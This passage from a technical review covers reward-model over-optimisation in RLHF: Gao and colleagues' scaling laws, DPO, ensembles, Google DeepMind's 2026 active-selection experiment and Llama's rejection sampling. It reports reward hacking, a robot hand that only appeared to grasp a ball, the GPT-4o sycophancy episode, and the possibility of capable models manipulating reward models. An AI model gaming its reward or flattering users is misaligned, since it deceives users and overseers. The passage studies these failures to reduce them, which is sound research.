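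Luck of this kind can't explain an actual fall in quality, which Gao and colleagues attribute to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when readers would find the answers too long. In other InstructGPT experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. In their interpretation, the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers account for most of b, while selection on luck lowers a. The experiment did not separate the two effects directly.

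### What raises the peak

Larger proxies did better. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the best-of-n coefficients a and b changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted all the proxies, and b shrank as they grew. A larger reward model therefore let the policy move further before quality fell, with no extra human judgements, though it needs a larger pretrained model to start from.

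More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Proxies that trained once on 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for chance, and four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and gave a much better gold score. Repeating comparisons therefore added almost nothing in this experiment, whereas pretraining text remains somewhat useful when repeated several times.

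Policy size had little effect on how quickly the policy over-optimised the proxy, at least across the two sizes compared. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The KL penalty protected against over-optimisation less than its place in the standard objective suggests. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without one. Adding it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping training early would have. That still helps a developer who can't see the gold score and so doesn't know where it peaks. The researchers warned that this result could depend heavily on the settings of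 their training algorithm.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation dispenses with the reward model by running the standard objective backwards. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales, so one can read off the score r that a given policy implies:

implied score of answer y = τ · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

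The rescaling adds the same constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt, so the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The method puts these implied scores into the usual loss for paired comparisons and adjusts the policy until the loss is small.

In the South African example with τ at 1, the best policy raised the Ramaphosa answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.73. That policy implies scores of 0.38 and −0.62, which are one point apart, like the reward model's scores. The direct method can reach the same policy without sampling new answers or using a second network, so it takes much less compute.

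Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation can be over-optimised even though it has no separate score to exploit. They trained open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation comparisons, using direct preference optimisation and two closely related methods, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

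Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. Runs with a weak penalty peaked after only a quarter of the comparisons and got worse as they trained on the rest. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once. The largest over-optimised less, and its quality declined little or not at all with one of the variants, which trains towards a fixed gap between the two implied scores instead of continually widening it.

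Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form that suited best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a curve that rises and then falls but do not determine its exact shape.

Training statistics did not predict over-optimisation. Among models of the same size, how accurately the implied scores predicted preferences had no clear relation to the quality of the summaries. Correcting for length did not fix over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

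Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example, in which a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two labels. One person preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The loss is lowest when the policy treats those two answers equally. The policy can do this by giving each half the probability, or by giving each the same tiny share and putting nearly everything on the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real prompts have a practically unlimited number of unjudged answers, and the comparisons do very little to keep probability away from them. In ordinary RLHF, the policy's new answers at least receive a score, however unreliable, whereas direct preference optimisation gives them no score at all.

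### How much a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias answered this question in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the gain grows no faster than the square root of K or of the logarithm of M, whichever is smaller.

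They proved this for a simplified world. There is a large collection of possible answers. The quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of the answers suitable. When p is close to 1, a comparison made for one prompt is useful for nearly all the others. People judge M pairs, and a policy may then use the labels in any way at all. Its average gain over a starting policy that knows nothing about quality is at most

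σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof gives two bounds on the gain, one of which uses only the KL divergence, K. For every positive number t, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimise this limit gives σ√(2K). A rough argument explains the square root. K nats are enough to pick the best of about e^K random answers, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. Setting N = e^K gives σ√(2K) again. This matches the early part of the curves in the 2022 experiment, where quality rose in proportion to d.

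The other bound depends only on the comparisons. M pairs contain at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The labels give no information about any other answer, so the expected quality of choosing one of those is only average. Even a policy that knew the exact quality of every answer in the data could do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. By the rule for normal draws, that limits the gain to about σ√(2 ln(2pM)), however the reward model is fitted.

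Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy's gain can come within a factor of √2 of the limit as the numbers grow. The policy compares every pair among about √(2M) answers once, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. It then chooses the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. With enough labels, noise doesn't change the conclusion, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and its share of wins stabilises.

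Collecting more human comparisons raises the ceiling slowly. If p = 1, meaning that comparisons carry over perfectly between prompts, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises ln(1 + 2M) from 9.9 to 14.5 and the ceiling from 4.45σ to 5.39σ. A hundredfold increase in comparisons therefore raises the ceiling by about a fifth. Doubling the ceiling from 4.45σ would take roughly 80 quadrillion comparisons. If comparisons carry over less well, the ceiling starts lower and rises faster. With p = 0.01, the same hundredfold increase raises it by 37%.

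The formula also suggests how far to move the policy. In the p = 1 case, 10,000 comparisons support about 10 nats of KL divergence, and a million support between 14 and 15. Stopping short of that distance gives up some of the possible gain, while going past it should add nothing. These figures suit best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, where much of the KL divergence comes from changes that don't affect quality.

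In this model the gain levels off at the ceiling, whereas the gold scores measured in 2022 fell. The difference comes from the reward model. The proxy in the proof scores each answer at its expected quality given all the labels, so an answer that nobody has judged gets an average score. A real proxy can mistakenly give such an answer a very high score. Better reward modelling could in principle prevent the fall, but raising the ceiling requires more information about the answers.

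To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot comparison site. The answers formed 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding all of a prompt's pairs at once. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

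For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. The result was similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which reweights the 8,192 sampled answers by their scores. Across all proxy sizes, the line in √(ln M) accounted for 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 94.7% to 96.3% with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones.

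The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't clearly distinguish ln M from √(ln M). For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M), and slightly better with noisy labels. √(ln M) fitted the larger proxies better when the labels were clean. The two forms are hard to tell apart because ln M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over the range tested. Under either form, each tenfold increase in comparisons gave a modest and roughly constant improvement.

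The proof's main weakness is its account of how reward models generalise. It treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so learning that one polite answer is good reveals nothing about the next. Real reward models work because similar answers share features, which the proof represents only roughly, with the single number p. The experiment is therefore the better reason to expect slow returns in practice, although it used no human labels and did not train a policy. The gold scores in the four prompts the researchers examined were also somewhat skewed rather than normally distributed.

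The formula also assumes that someone chooses all the pairs before seeing any labels or knowing anything about the answers' quality. A developer can instead use the labels collected so far to choose which answers to compare next, as Google DeepMind did in its 2026 experiment.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Several methods are meant to keep a policy from benefiting when a reward model overrates an answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. The five models tend to give similar scores to answers like those in the training data and different scores to unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread in scores can be used as a warning that an answer may be overrated.

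They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty based on the scores' variance. In their main best-of-n results, the penalty was half the variance. Suppose all five proxies score a sensible answer at 2, and a strange answer gets 6, 1, 2, 1 and 2. The strange answer wins on the average, by 2.4 to 2, but loses on the lowest score, by 1 to 2, and with the variance penalty, by 0.68 to 2.

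The experiment followed the 2022 design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, in the main tests, 44-million-parameter proxies. In half of the runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single proxies. With flipped labels, it was 70% to 75% higher. Best-of-n showed no over-optimisation with either pessimistic score, but it did with the plain average when labels were flipped.

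Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation, and a KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which removed much of the gain. Using an ensemble added to the gains from larger proxies or more comparisons. Since all five proxies learned from the same labels, the method used more computation to get more out of existing human judgements.

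Later results are less encouraging. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared several remedies in one simulated setup. Their ensemble used three smaller proxies with about the same total size as the single proxy in the other runs. They also tested their own method. Reinforcement learning in their setup samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. Their method estimates how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to move an answer to the other side of the average. Answers that need only a small change get less weight in the update, and those that need the smallest change count in the opposite direction.

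The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold judge scored the trained model's answer above a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Plain reinforcement learning | Ensemble with variance penalty | Down-weighting fragile scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
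| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

On summaries, the ensemble did worse than plain reinforcement learning with all four policies. This may be partly because its members were smaller, but larger members brought no improvement when the researchers tried them with the smallest policy. On instructions, plain reinforcement learning left both models worse than before, while the ensemble left them about as good as they had been. Ono and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Eisenstein and colleagues about the main weakness of ensembles. When every member has learned the same mistake, the members agree, so a penalty on disagreement does nothing. Proxies that learn from the same comparisons are likely to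 share mistakes that come from those comparisons.

Down-weighting fragile scores helped most where the reward model was small or had few comparisons to learn from, and made little difference for the better summarisation models. It did not replace the KL penalty, because with a very weak penalty of 0.001 the gold score collapsed with or without down-weighting. At 0.01, down-weighting ended training with a higher gold score than plain reinforcement learning had reached at its peak, so it did more than stop the policy early. The researchers chose the settings for every method using the gold judge's scores. A developer working with people would have to collect new human judgements to get that information.

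### Fresh comparisons

The more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the answers the policy has started to write, because the proxy becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Ono and colleagues found that as plain reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, the level of chance.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model along the way. Suppose that the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, that a and b stay the same throughout, and that the distances add up. The final gain is then larger by

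b · d · ln k

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, one stage reaches a peak gain of 1.36 at d = 2.7. Covering the same distance in two stages would give 2.30. The extra gain comes entirely from reducing the b term, which the researchers connect with unfamiliar answers. Choosing answers that scored well by luck would reduce the gain as much as before.

This is a prediction, and its assumptions can't hold indefinitely, because the formula implies unlimited gains from unlimited stages. The formula also leaves out the cost of labels, since each new stage needs enough comparisons to train a working reward model. In the 2022 experiment, proxy reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons.

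OpenAI had already worked this way in the Reddit study. The labels for its last reward model included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained against the previous reward model. Stiennon and colleagues did not separate the effect of these fresh comparisons from that of having more comparisons.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

A gold model makes it possible to draw these curves, but its judgements are easier to learn than a person's because it applies one fixed standard, while people differ from one another and change their minds. Researchers usually correct for this by flipping some labels at random, but random errors average out as comparisons accumulate. People's errors are often systematic, such as a preference for longer answers, and more comparisons then reinforce the error in the reward model.

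Gold models and proxies both start from pretrained language models, and in the 2022 experiment both came from the GPT-3 family. Gao and colleagues warn that the two models' errors may therefore be correlated. If both overlook the same flaw, the gold score will stay high while a person would see the answers getting worse, and the experiment will understate over-optimisation. A gold model is least trustworthy at large distances from the starting model, because it too has learned from a limited range of answers.

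*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model as a lossy compression of what people want. The model combines many qualities into one score, so a valid proof and a convincing fake can score the same. The simulated experiments treat a larger model's score as the truth, so they measure how well a small model imitates that score and miss whatever the larger model failed to learn about what people want.

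The policies of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought more capable systems might one day do so, and warned that their formulas could then no longer hold.

Over-optimisation could occur even if a reward model copied people's choices perfectly, because people can choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself so that it only appeared to hold the ball, and the people judging it approved. A chatbot can similarly give answers that please users without being good for them, which became a public problem for OpenAI with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

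## Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment on choosing which answers to compare

Developers usually sample two answers to each prompt without considering what the reward model has already learned, ask someone to choose between them, and train on the choices afterwards. In March 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported a procedure that needed about a tenth as many comparisons. The team updated its models continually as choices came in, and selected the pairs of answers on which the models' predictions disagreed most. A simulated judge made the choices, so the experiment does not show whether human judges would produce the same saving.

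### Why a fixed reward model stops helping

An earlier study, *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), had found that the standard method gives diminishing returns. The researchers trained more than 20 policies and reward models, with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, on chat, mathematics and code. They gathered over 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning and tracked the policy as it trained on them. Its score from the reward model rose steadily, but its results on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly at first and then barely moved.

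The total gains were modest. A 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five tests before reinforcement learning. Training with a reward model of the same size and four sampled answers per prompt raised the average to 52.3, and 16 answers per prompt raised it to 53.0. A 32-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 53.5 with four answers and 53.6 with 16. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell as the policy grew, from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

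These results come from adding prompts for the policy while leaving the reward model unchanged. More data for the reward model did help. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to up to 11,000 mathematics questions, and best-of-n accuracy rose almost in a straight line as they added questions. Adding new questions helped more than adding solutions to existing ones. They suspected that errors in the reward model held back the policy.

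Adding prompts can even make the trained model worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this happened when the share of newly collected training data was raised from 10% to 20% or 50%. The researchers took this as a sign that good prompts were scarce. If the reward model is the bottleneck, human effort is best spent correcting its errors on the answers the policy now gives.

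### Four ways to collect comparisons

The Google DeepMind team compared four algorithms using a model of about 9 billion parameters from Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models.

| Algorithm | Model that writes the answers | Pair sent for comparison | When the models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two sampled answers | Once, after all the choices are in |
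| Periodic | The model from the latest retraining | Two sampled answers | Every 400 batches, by retraining from the start on all choices so far |
| Online | The current model | Two of 16 answers, picked at random | After every batch of 64 choices |
| Online with information-directed exploration | The current model | The two of 16 answers that the reward model is least sure how to compare | After every batch of 64 choices |

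With offline collection, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. The periodic method reduces this mismatch, and OpenAI similarly collected its Reddit comparisons in rounds. A period of 400 batches, with 64 choices per batch, gives 25,600 choices between retrainings. Shorter periods work better but require more training runs. The online algorithms avoid these repeated runs by making small changes to the same two models throughout.

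The team also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. This worked somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online algorithm that used a reward model.

### One step with information-directed exploration

Each step begins with 64 prompts. The current policy generates 16 answers to each, which makes 120 possible pairs per prompt. The algorithm can get feedback on only one of those pairs, so it needs an estimate of how much it would learn from each.

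The estimate comes from an ensemble. The reward model's main output produces the score used in training, and 100 additional small networks, called heads, each produce their own score from the same underlying representation of the answer. Each head combines a network whose random weights never change with one that learns from the choices. Where there have been many relevant choices, the learning networks correct for the random ones and the heads give similar scores, but elsewhere the random networks keep the scores different. The heads add less than 5% to the model's parameters.

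For every pair, each head gives a probability that the first answer would win. The algorithm selects the pair whose 100 probabilities have the largest variance.

High variance means that the heads' predictions differ, which is not the same as a close contest. If all 100 heads give a pair a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome. If half of the heads give 0.9 and the other half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.16. The choice will then be strong evidence for one group of heads over the other, carrying about 0.53 bits of information about which group is right.

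In one of the team's examples, the model has to say whether a comment about getting water from lettuce, cucumbers and berries expresses a positive or a negative sentiment. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral". Choosing between those two shows how the judge wants the model to treat a factual remark with a mildly encouraging tone, which applies to many other comments. The team took this example from the start of training. As choices accumulate, the heads may come to agree on which answer is better, and comparing the pair would then no longer be useful.

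Coste and colleagues had used disagreement within an ensemble to lower the scores of answers that a reward model might be overrating. This experiment uses disagreement to choose which answers to compare. Both methods can miss mistakes that the whole ensemble shares, because those mistakes produce no disagreement. Shared mistakes are more likely in this experiment because the heads have most of their network in common.

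When the 64 choices arrive, the algorithm updates the reward model with the usual loss for paired comparisons, then updates each head separately. For each prompt, it then trains the policy on the pair the judge compared and on the pair formed by the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers. Next, it samples 16 answers to each of 64 new prompts and trains the policy on two unjudged pairs per prompt with wide score gaps. A batch of 64 choices thus supports training on 128 prompts, for which the policy writes 2,048 answers.

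### The nudge that prevents a collapse

Earlier online algorithms improved for a number of batches and then got rapidly worse. The team's remedy was a small change to the training signal. For an answer Y paired with an answer Y′, the signal is

signal for Y = P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + ε

where the reward model supplies the probability and ε is a small positive number that the team calls an affirmative nudge. A positive signal makes Y more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, in proportion to its size. A further term keeps the policy from changing too quickly.

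The update uses each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives Y a 73% chance of beating Y′, then without the nudge the signals are +0.23 for Y and −0.23 for Y′. With ε at 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, they become +0.28 and −0.18. The update still favors Y over Y′, but the two signals now add up to +0.10 instead of zero.

This probably helps because lowering one answer's probability does not determine which other answers become more likely. Some of these may be strange answers that the reward model has never scored, a problem similar to the one Rafailov and colleagues described with direct preference optimisation. A net positive signal favours answers that the language model has just written and the reward model has just scored.

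The team also tried two alternatives, either going back to a copy of the policy saved before the decline or lowering the learning rate to delay the decline. Both gave lower win rates than the nudge.

### The measured gain and the projected one

The team measured success by win rate, how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline model's. With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Periodic and plain online training did better than offline training, but *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, from the newsletter The Salt, points out that neither matched information-directed exploration. Some of the reduction in choices therefore came from keeping the models up to date, and the rest from selecting which pairs to compare.

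The team illustrates the difference with a multiple-choice question. If a person had walked at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h, they would have gone 20 km further, and the model must find the distance they actually walked. The offline model set up the right equations but made an algebra mistake, got 33.33 km, and answered that none of the options was correct. The model trained with exploration calculated that an extra 4 km/h takes five hours to add 20 km, so the person walked 50 km. The team picked this example for its simplicity, and it does not show how much mathematical accuracy improved overall.

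The paper also gives a much larger figure, a thousandfold saving at one million choices. This is a projection. The team fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate w after n choices:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

The win rate is 50% when n = a, and b sets how fast losses shrink after that. The team extended the two curves and predicted that exploration with a million choices would match offline training with a billion.

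If exploration has the exponent b₁ and offline training has b₂, setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to n raised to the power b₁/b₂ − 1. The predicted rise from tenfold at 20,000 choices to a thousandfold at a million requires b₁ to be about 2.2 times b₂. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million choices would be about seventyfold. The prediction also requires the offline curve to hold up to a billion choices, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the measured comparison. The formula assumes that both methods eventually win every time. The saving would shrink if exploration levelled off first, but if offline training did, no number of offline choices would be enough to catch up.

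Each choice carries at most one bit, so a million choices could improve the model as much as a billion offline ones only if the offline choices contributed no more than a thousandth of a bit each, on average, to the final result. That could happen if most of them compared answers so much worse than the improved model's that they were of little use in improving it further, but no one has measured this.

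### How this fits with the ceiling on comparisons

A tenfold saving is compatible with the slowly rising ceiling that Aouad and colleagues found, because slow growth makes large savings easier to achieve. When the curve is nearly flat, a method that is slightly better at every point can match another with far fewer comparisons.

If comparisons carry over perfectly between prompts, their formula puts the ceiling on answer quality at 4.60 standard deviations for 20,000 comparisons and 5.08 for 200,000. A method would need to improve quality by only 10% to match the result of 200,000 comparisons with 20,000, and by about 21% to match the result of a billion with a million.

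The two studies also used different measures. Aouad and colleagues recorded the average gold score at whichever number of samples gave the best result, while the Google DeepMind team recorded win rates. The same improvement can look faster in win rates than in average scores. If a policy is as good as picking the best of N random answers, and the judge makes no random errors, it beats a single random answer with probability N/(N + 1). Raising N from 100 to 10,000 cuts its loss rate from about 1% to 0.01%, but raises the average quality of the chosen answer only from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations. If N grows as a power of the number of comparisons, the loss rate falls along a curve like the team's, while quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

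The theorem also assumes pairs fixed in advance, whereas the exploration algorithm uses earlier choices to pick later pairs. In the theorem's simplified setting, the construction in the proof uses 20,000 fixed comparisons to rank 200 answers completely. A developer who sees each result before choosing the next pair could instead compare each winner with a new answer. Without noise, this change alone would let 20,000 comparisons find the best of 20,001 answers, which by the same square-root rule lies about 37% further above the average than the best of 200.

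Even the knockout could not exceed the theorem's ceiling in that setting, because each answer is still drawn at random when it first enters a comparison. The online algorithms make a more fundamental change by updating the policy that writes the answers. After every 64 choices, the policy becomes a little more likely to write good answers, so later comparisons are between better candidates. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection and policy training to future work, so their ceiling neither confirms nor rules out the thousandfold projection.

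### Other tests of active selection

Other researchers have had mixed results with choosing which answers to compare. A forerunner of the 2026 experiment, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), found that an ensemble could perform well with far fewer queries than passive exploration, which compares whatever two answers the language model produces. Its best method picked two of the ensemble's possible scoring rules at random and compared the answer that each rated highest. However, the 2024 study improved only the reward model and left the language model unchanged.

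The most direct challenge comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using online direct preference optimisation, which keeps collecting comparisons of the model's latest answers during training. Active selection barely improved the win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They argue that random pairs are already informative because a well-pretrained model's own answers vary enough.

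Active selection prevented some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, using a safety-trained judge, random selection lowered its scores on general tests by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs. Active selection left them unchanged. The win rate alone would not reliably reveal such failures. With the weakest judge, some policies won over 90% of comparisons while their general test scores fell by more than ten points.

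Their selection rule was very different from Google DeepMind's. It first selected the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the answer pairs with the widest gap between the scores implied by the policy. It had no ensemble to separate uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge from ordinary variation, and the selected pairs trained the policy directly. The result is stronger evidence against that rule than against active selection in general.

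The best pairs to compare may depend on what they are used for. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models write candidate answers and a large language model judge the selected pairs. Selecting the pair with the most uncertain outcome, a rule close to Google DeepMind's, did worse than two new rules that favoured pairs with a large gap in quality. Data chosen by the new rules matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the annotations. A wide gap gives the policy a clear example of what to do and what to avoid, even when the reward model could have predicted the winner. Google DeepMind's algorithm collects judgements on uncertain pairs, which improve the reward model, and then trains the policy partly on wide-gap pairs that need no new judgement.

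Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give a further, theoretical reason why the choice of pair matters. They studied algorithms that favour answers whose quality is uncertain but might be high. If there is one good answer and two bad ones, and the algorithm has not yet tried the good one, it may keep sampling the two bad answers because it is unsure how each compares with the good one. Comparing the bad answers with each other does not reduce that uncertainty, so this can go on for an extremely long time. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Google DeepMind's rule instead measures uncertainty about the comparison itself, though it can only choose among the 16 answers that the policy wrote.

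Other studies in which exploration helped have usually found smaller gains. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added a bonus for kinds of answers that past comparisons had covered poorly. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on a set of general prompts was 92.8%, compared with 91.2% for plain online training. On AlpacaEval 2, which used a different judge, the bonus raised the result from 36.1 to 41.6. In a separate coding experiment with feedback from running the programs, it raised the share of medium-difficulty problems solved at the first attempt from 14.5% to 18.8%. These figures measure differences in quality after equal training, not savings in labels, so they can't be compared directly with the tenfold result.

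### From a simulator to people

The simulated judge in Google DeepMind's experiment was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. It made the choices used in training and also determined the final win rates, so the experiment tests how quickly an algorithm can learn one judge's preferences. If the judge unduly favored a confident tone, an efficient algorithm would learn that sooner too, and its win rate would rise. Scoring the final models with a different judge, or with people, would help show whether the answers had improved or only matched the first judge's biases more closely.

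There appears to be no published replication in which people judge the answers. The closest evidence is from *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which tested another selection method on pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, requesting labels in batches of 50. As scored by two other reward models, reward models trained on the selected pairs were better at picking the best of eight answers than those trained with competing selection rules. But an algorithm using a stored dataset can request labels only for pairs that someone has already collected, not for the new answers of an improving policy, which is where much of the online gain should come from.

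Using people instead of a simulator would also add delays. At 64 choices per batch, 20,000 choices take more than 300 rounds, and each round must finish before the next can start. A simulator answers almost at once, while a group of labellers might take minutes or hours. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) calls it impractical to need a person's feedback at every round, and proposes updating less often so that people can judge larger batches in parallel. Larger batches would lose some of the benefit of reacting to each result.

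The saving is also measured in choices rather than working time, and informative choices may take longer to make. In another of the team's examples, about why the US government restricted gold ownership in 1933, the least informative pair was two nearly identical sentences, while the most informative was two answers of several paragraphs that reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. If such pairs took a labeller three times as long to read and judge, making a tenth as many choices would cut working time only about threefold.

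People would also disagree about some informative pairs. One labeller may call the comment about cucumbers positive and another neutral, and the reward model would need several opinions to learn that the disagreement is real. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the labeller as well as the pair, sending each question to someone whose expertise makes the answer most useful, but the Google DeepMind experiment had only one judge.

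## Meta's models, 2023 to 2026: using scores to make new training text

Developers can use a reward model to turn a language model's own output into training text. They train the language model on the winner of best-of-n by next-token prediction, as if a person had written it, instead of showing the winner to a user. Meta used this method, called rejection sampling, in two generations of its open-weight Llama models. In 2026 its researchers brought scoring into pretraining as well. Making text this way requires computation instead of writers' time, which would matter a great deal if human text ran short. The main objection is that models trained on their own output tend to get worse.

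### Rejection sampling in Llama 2

Meta began Llama 2's post-training with demonstrations and stopped collecting them after 27,540. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a check of 180 human-written answers against answers from a model trained on such demonstrations. The model's answers were often just as good, so Meta shifted its paid annotation work to comparisons. It collected 1,418,091 of these, about 22 times as many as OpenAI had in the Reddit study.

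Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked how much better the chosen answer was. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two sometimes conflict. The helpfulness model predicted 63% of annotators' choices on new helpfulness comparisons. It got 81% right when the annotator had called the chosen answer significantly better, and 55% when the two answers were nearly equal. Accuracy was still rising as Meta collected more comparisons.

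In each round of rejection sampling, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several answers to every prompt, the best reward model so far scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answers. The smaller Llama 2 models trained on these answers instead of their own. Meta made five successive versions. It used rejection sampling alone until the fourth, and after that followed it with proximal policy optimisation.

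Unlike best-of-n, rejection sampling needs the extra samples only during training. Repeated rounds also multiply the effect. Suppose a model learns to reproduce the winners of best-of-10 exactly. Picking the best of ten answers from the new model is then equivalent to picking the best of 100 from the old one, and six such rounds are equivalent to picking the best of a million. Real fine-tuning reproduces the winners only roughly, but a few rounds scored by the same reward model can still lead to over-optimisation. Meta therefore collected new comparisons on the latest model's answers before each round.

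Training only on the highest-scoring answers can also make a model lose abilities. The third version of Llama 2, which trained only on answers sampled from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all previous versions to the training set. The researchers reported that this solved the problem, but gave no figures.

### Llama 3: cleaning up after the reward model

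According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training. The latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best one. Meta fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers, then trained it further with direct preference optimisation, which worked better than proximal policy optimisation. Meta did not report the total number of human comparisons it used for Llama 3, but 82% of them were in general English.

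Annotators could also improve the winning answer, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. The reward model then learned from all three answers, with the edited one ranked first, the original winner second and the loser third.

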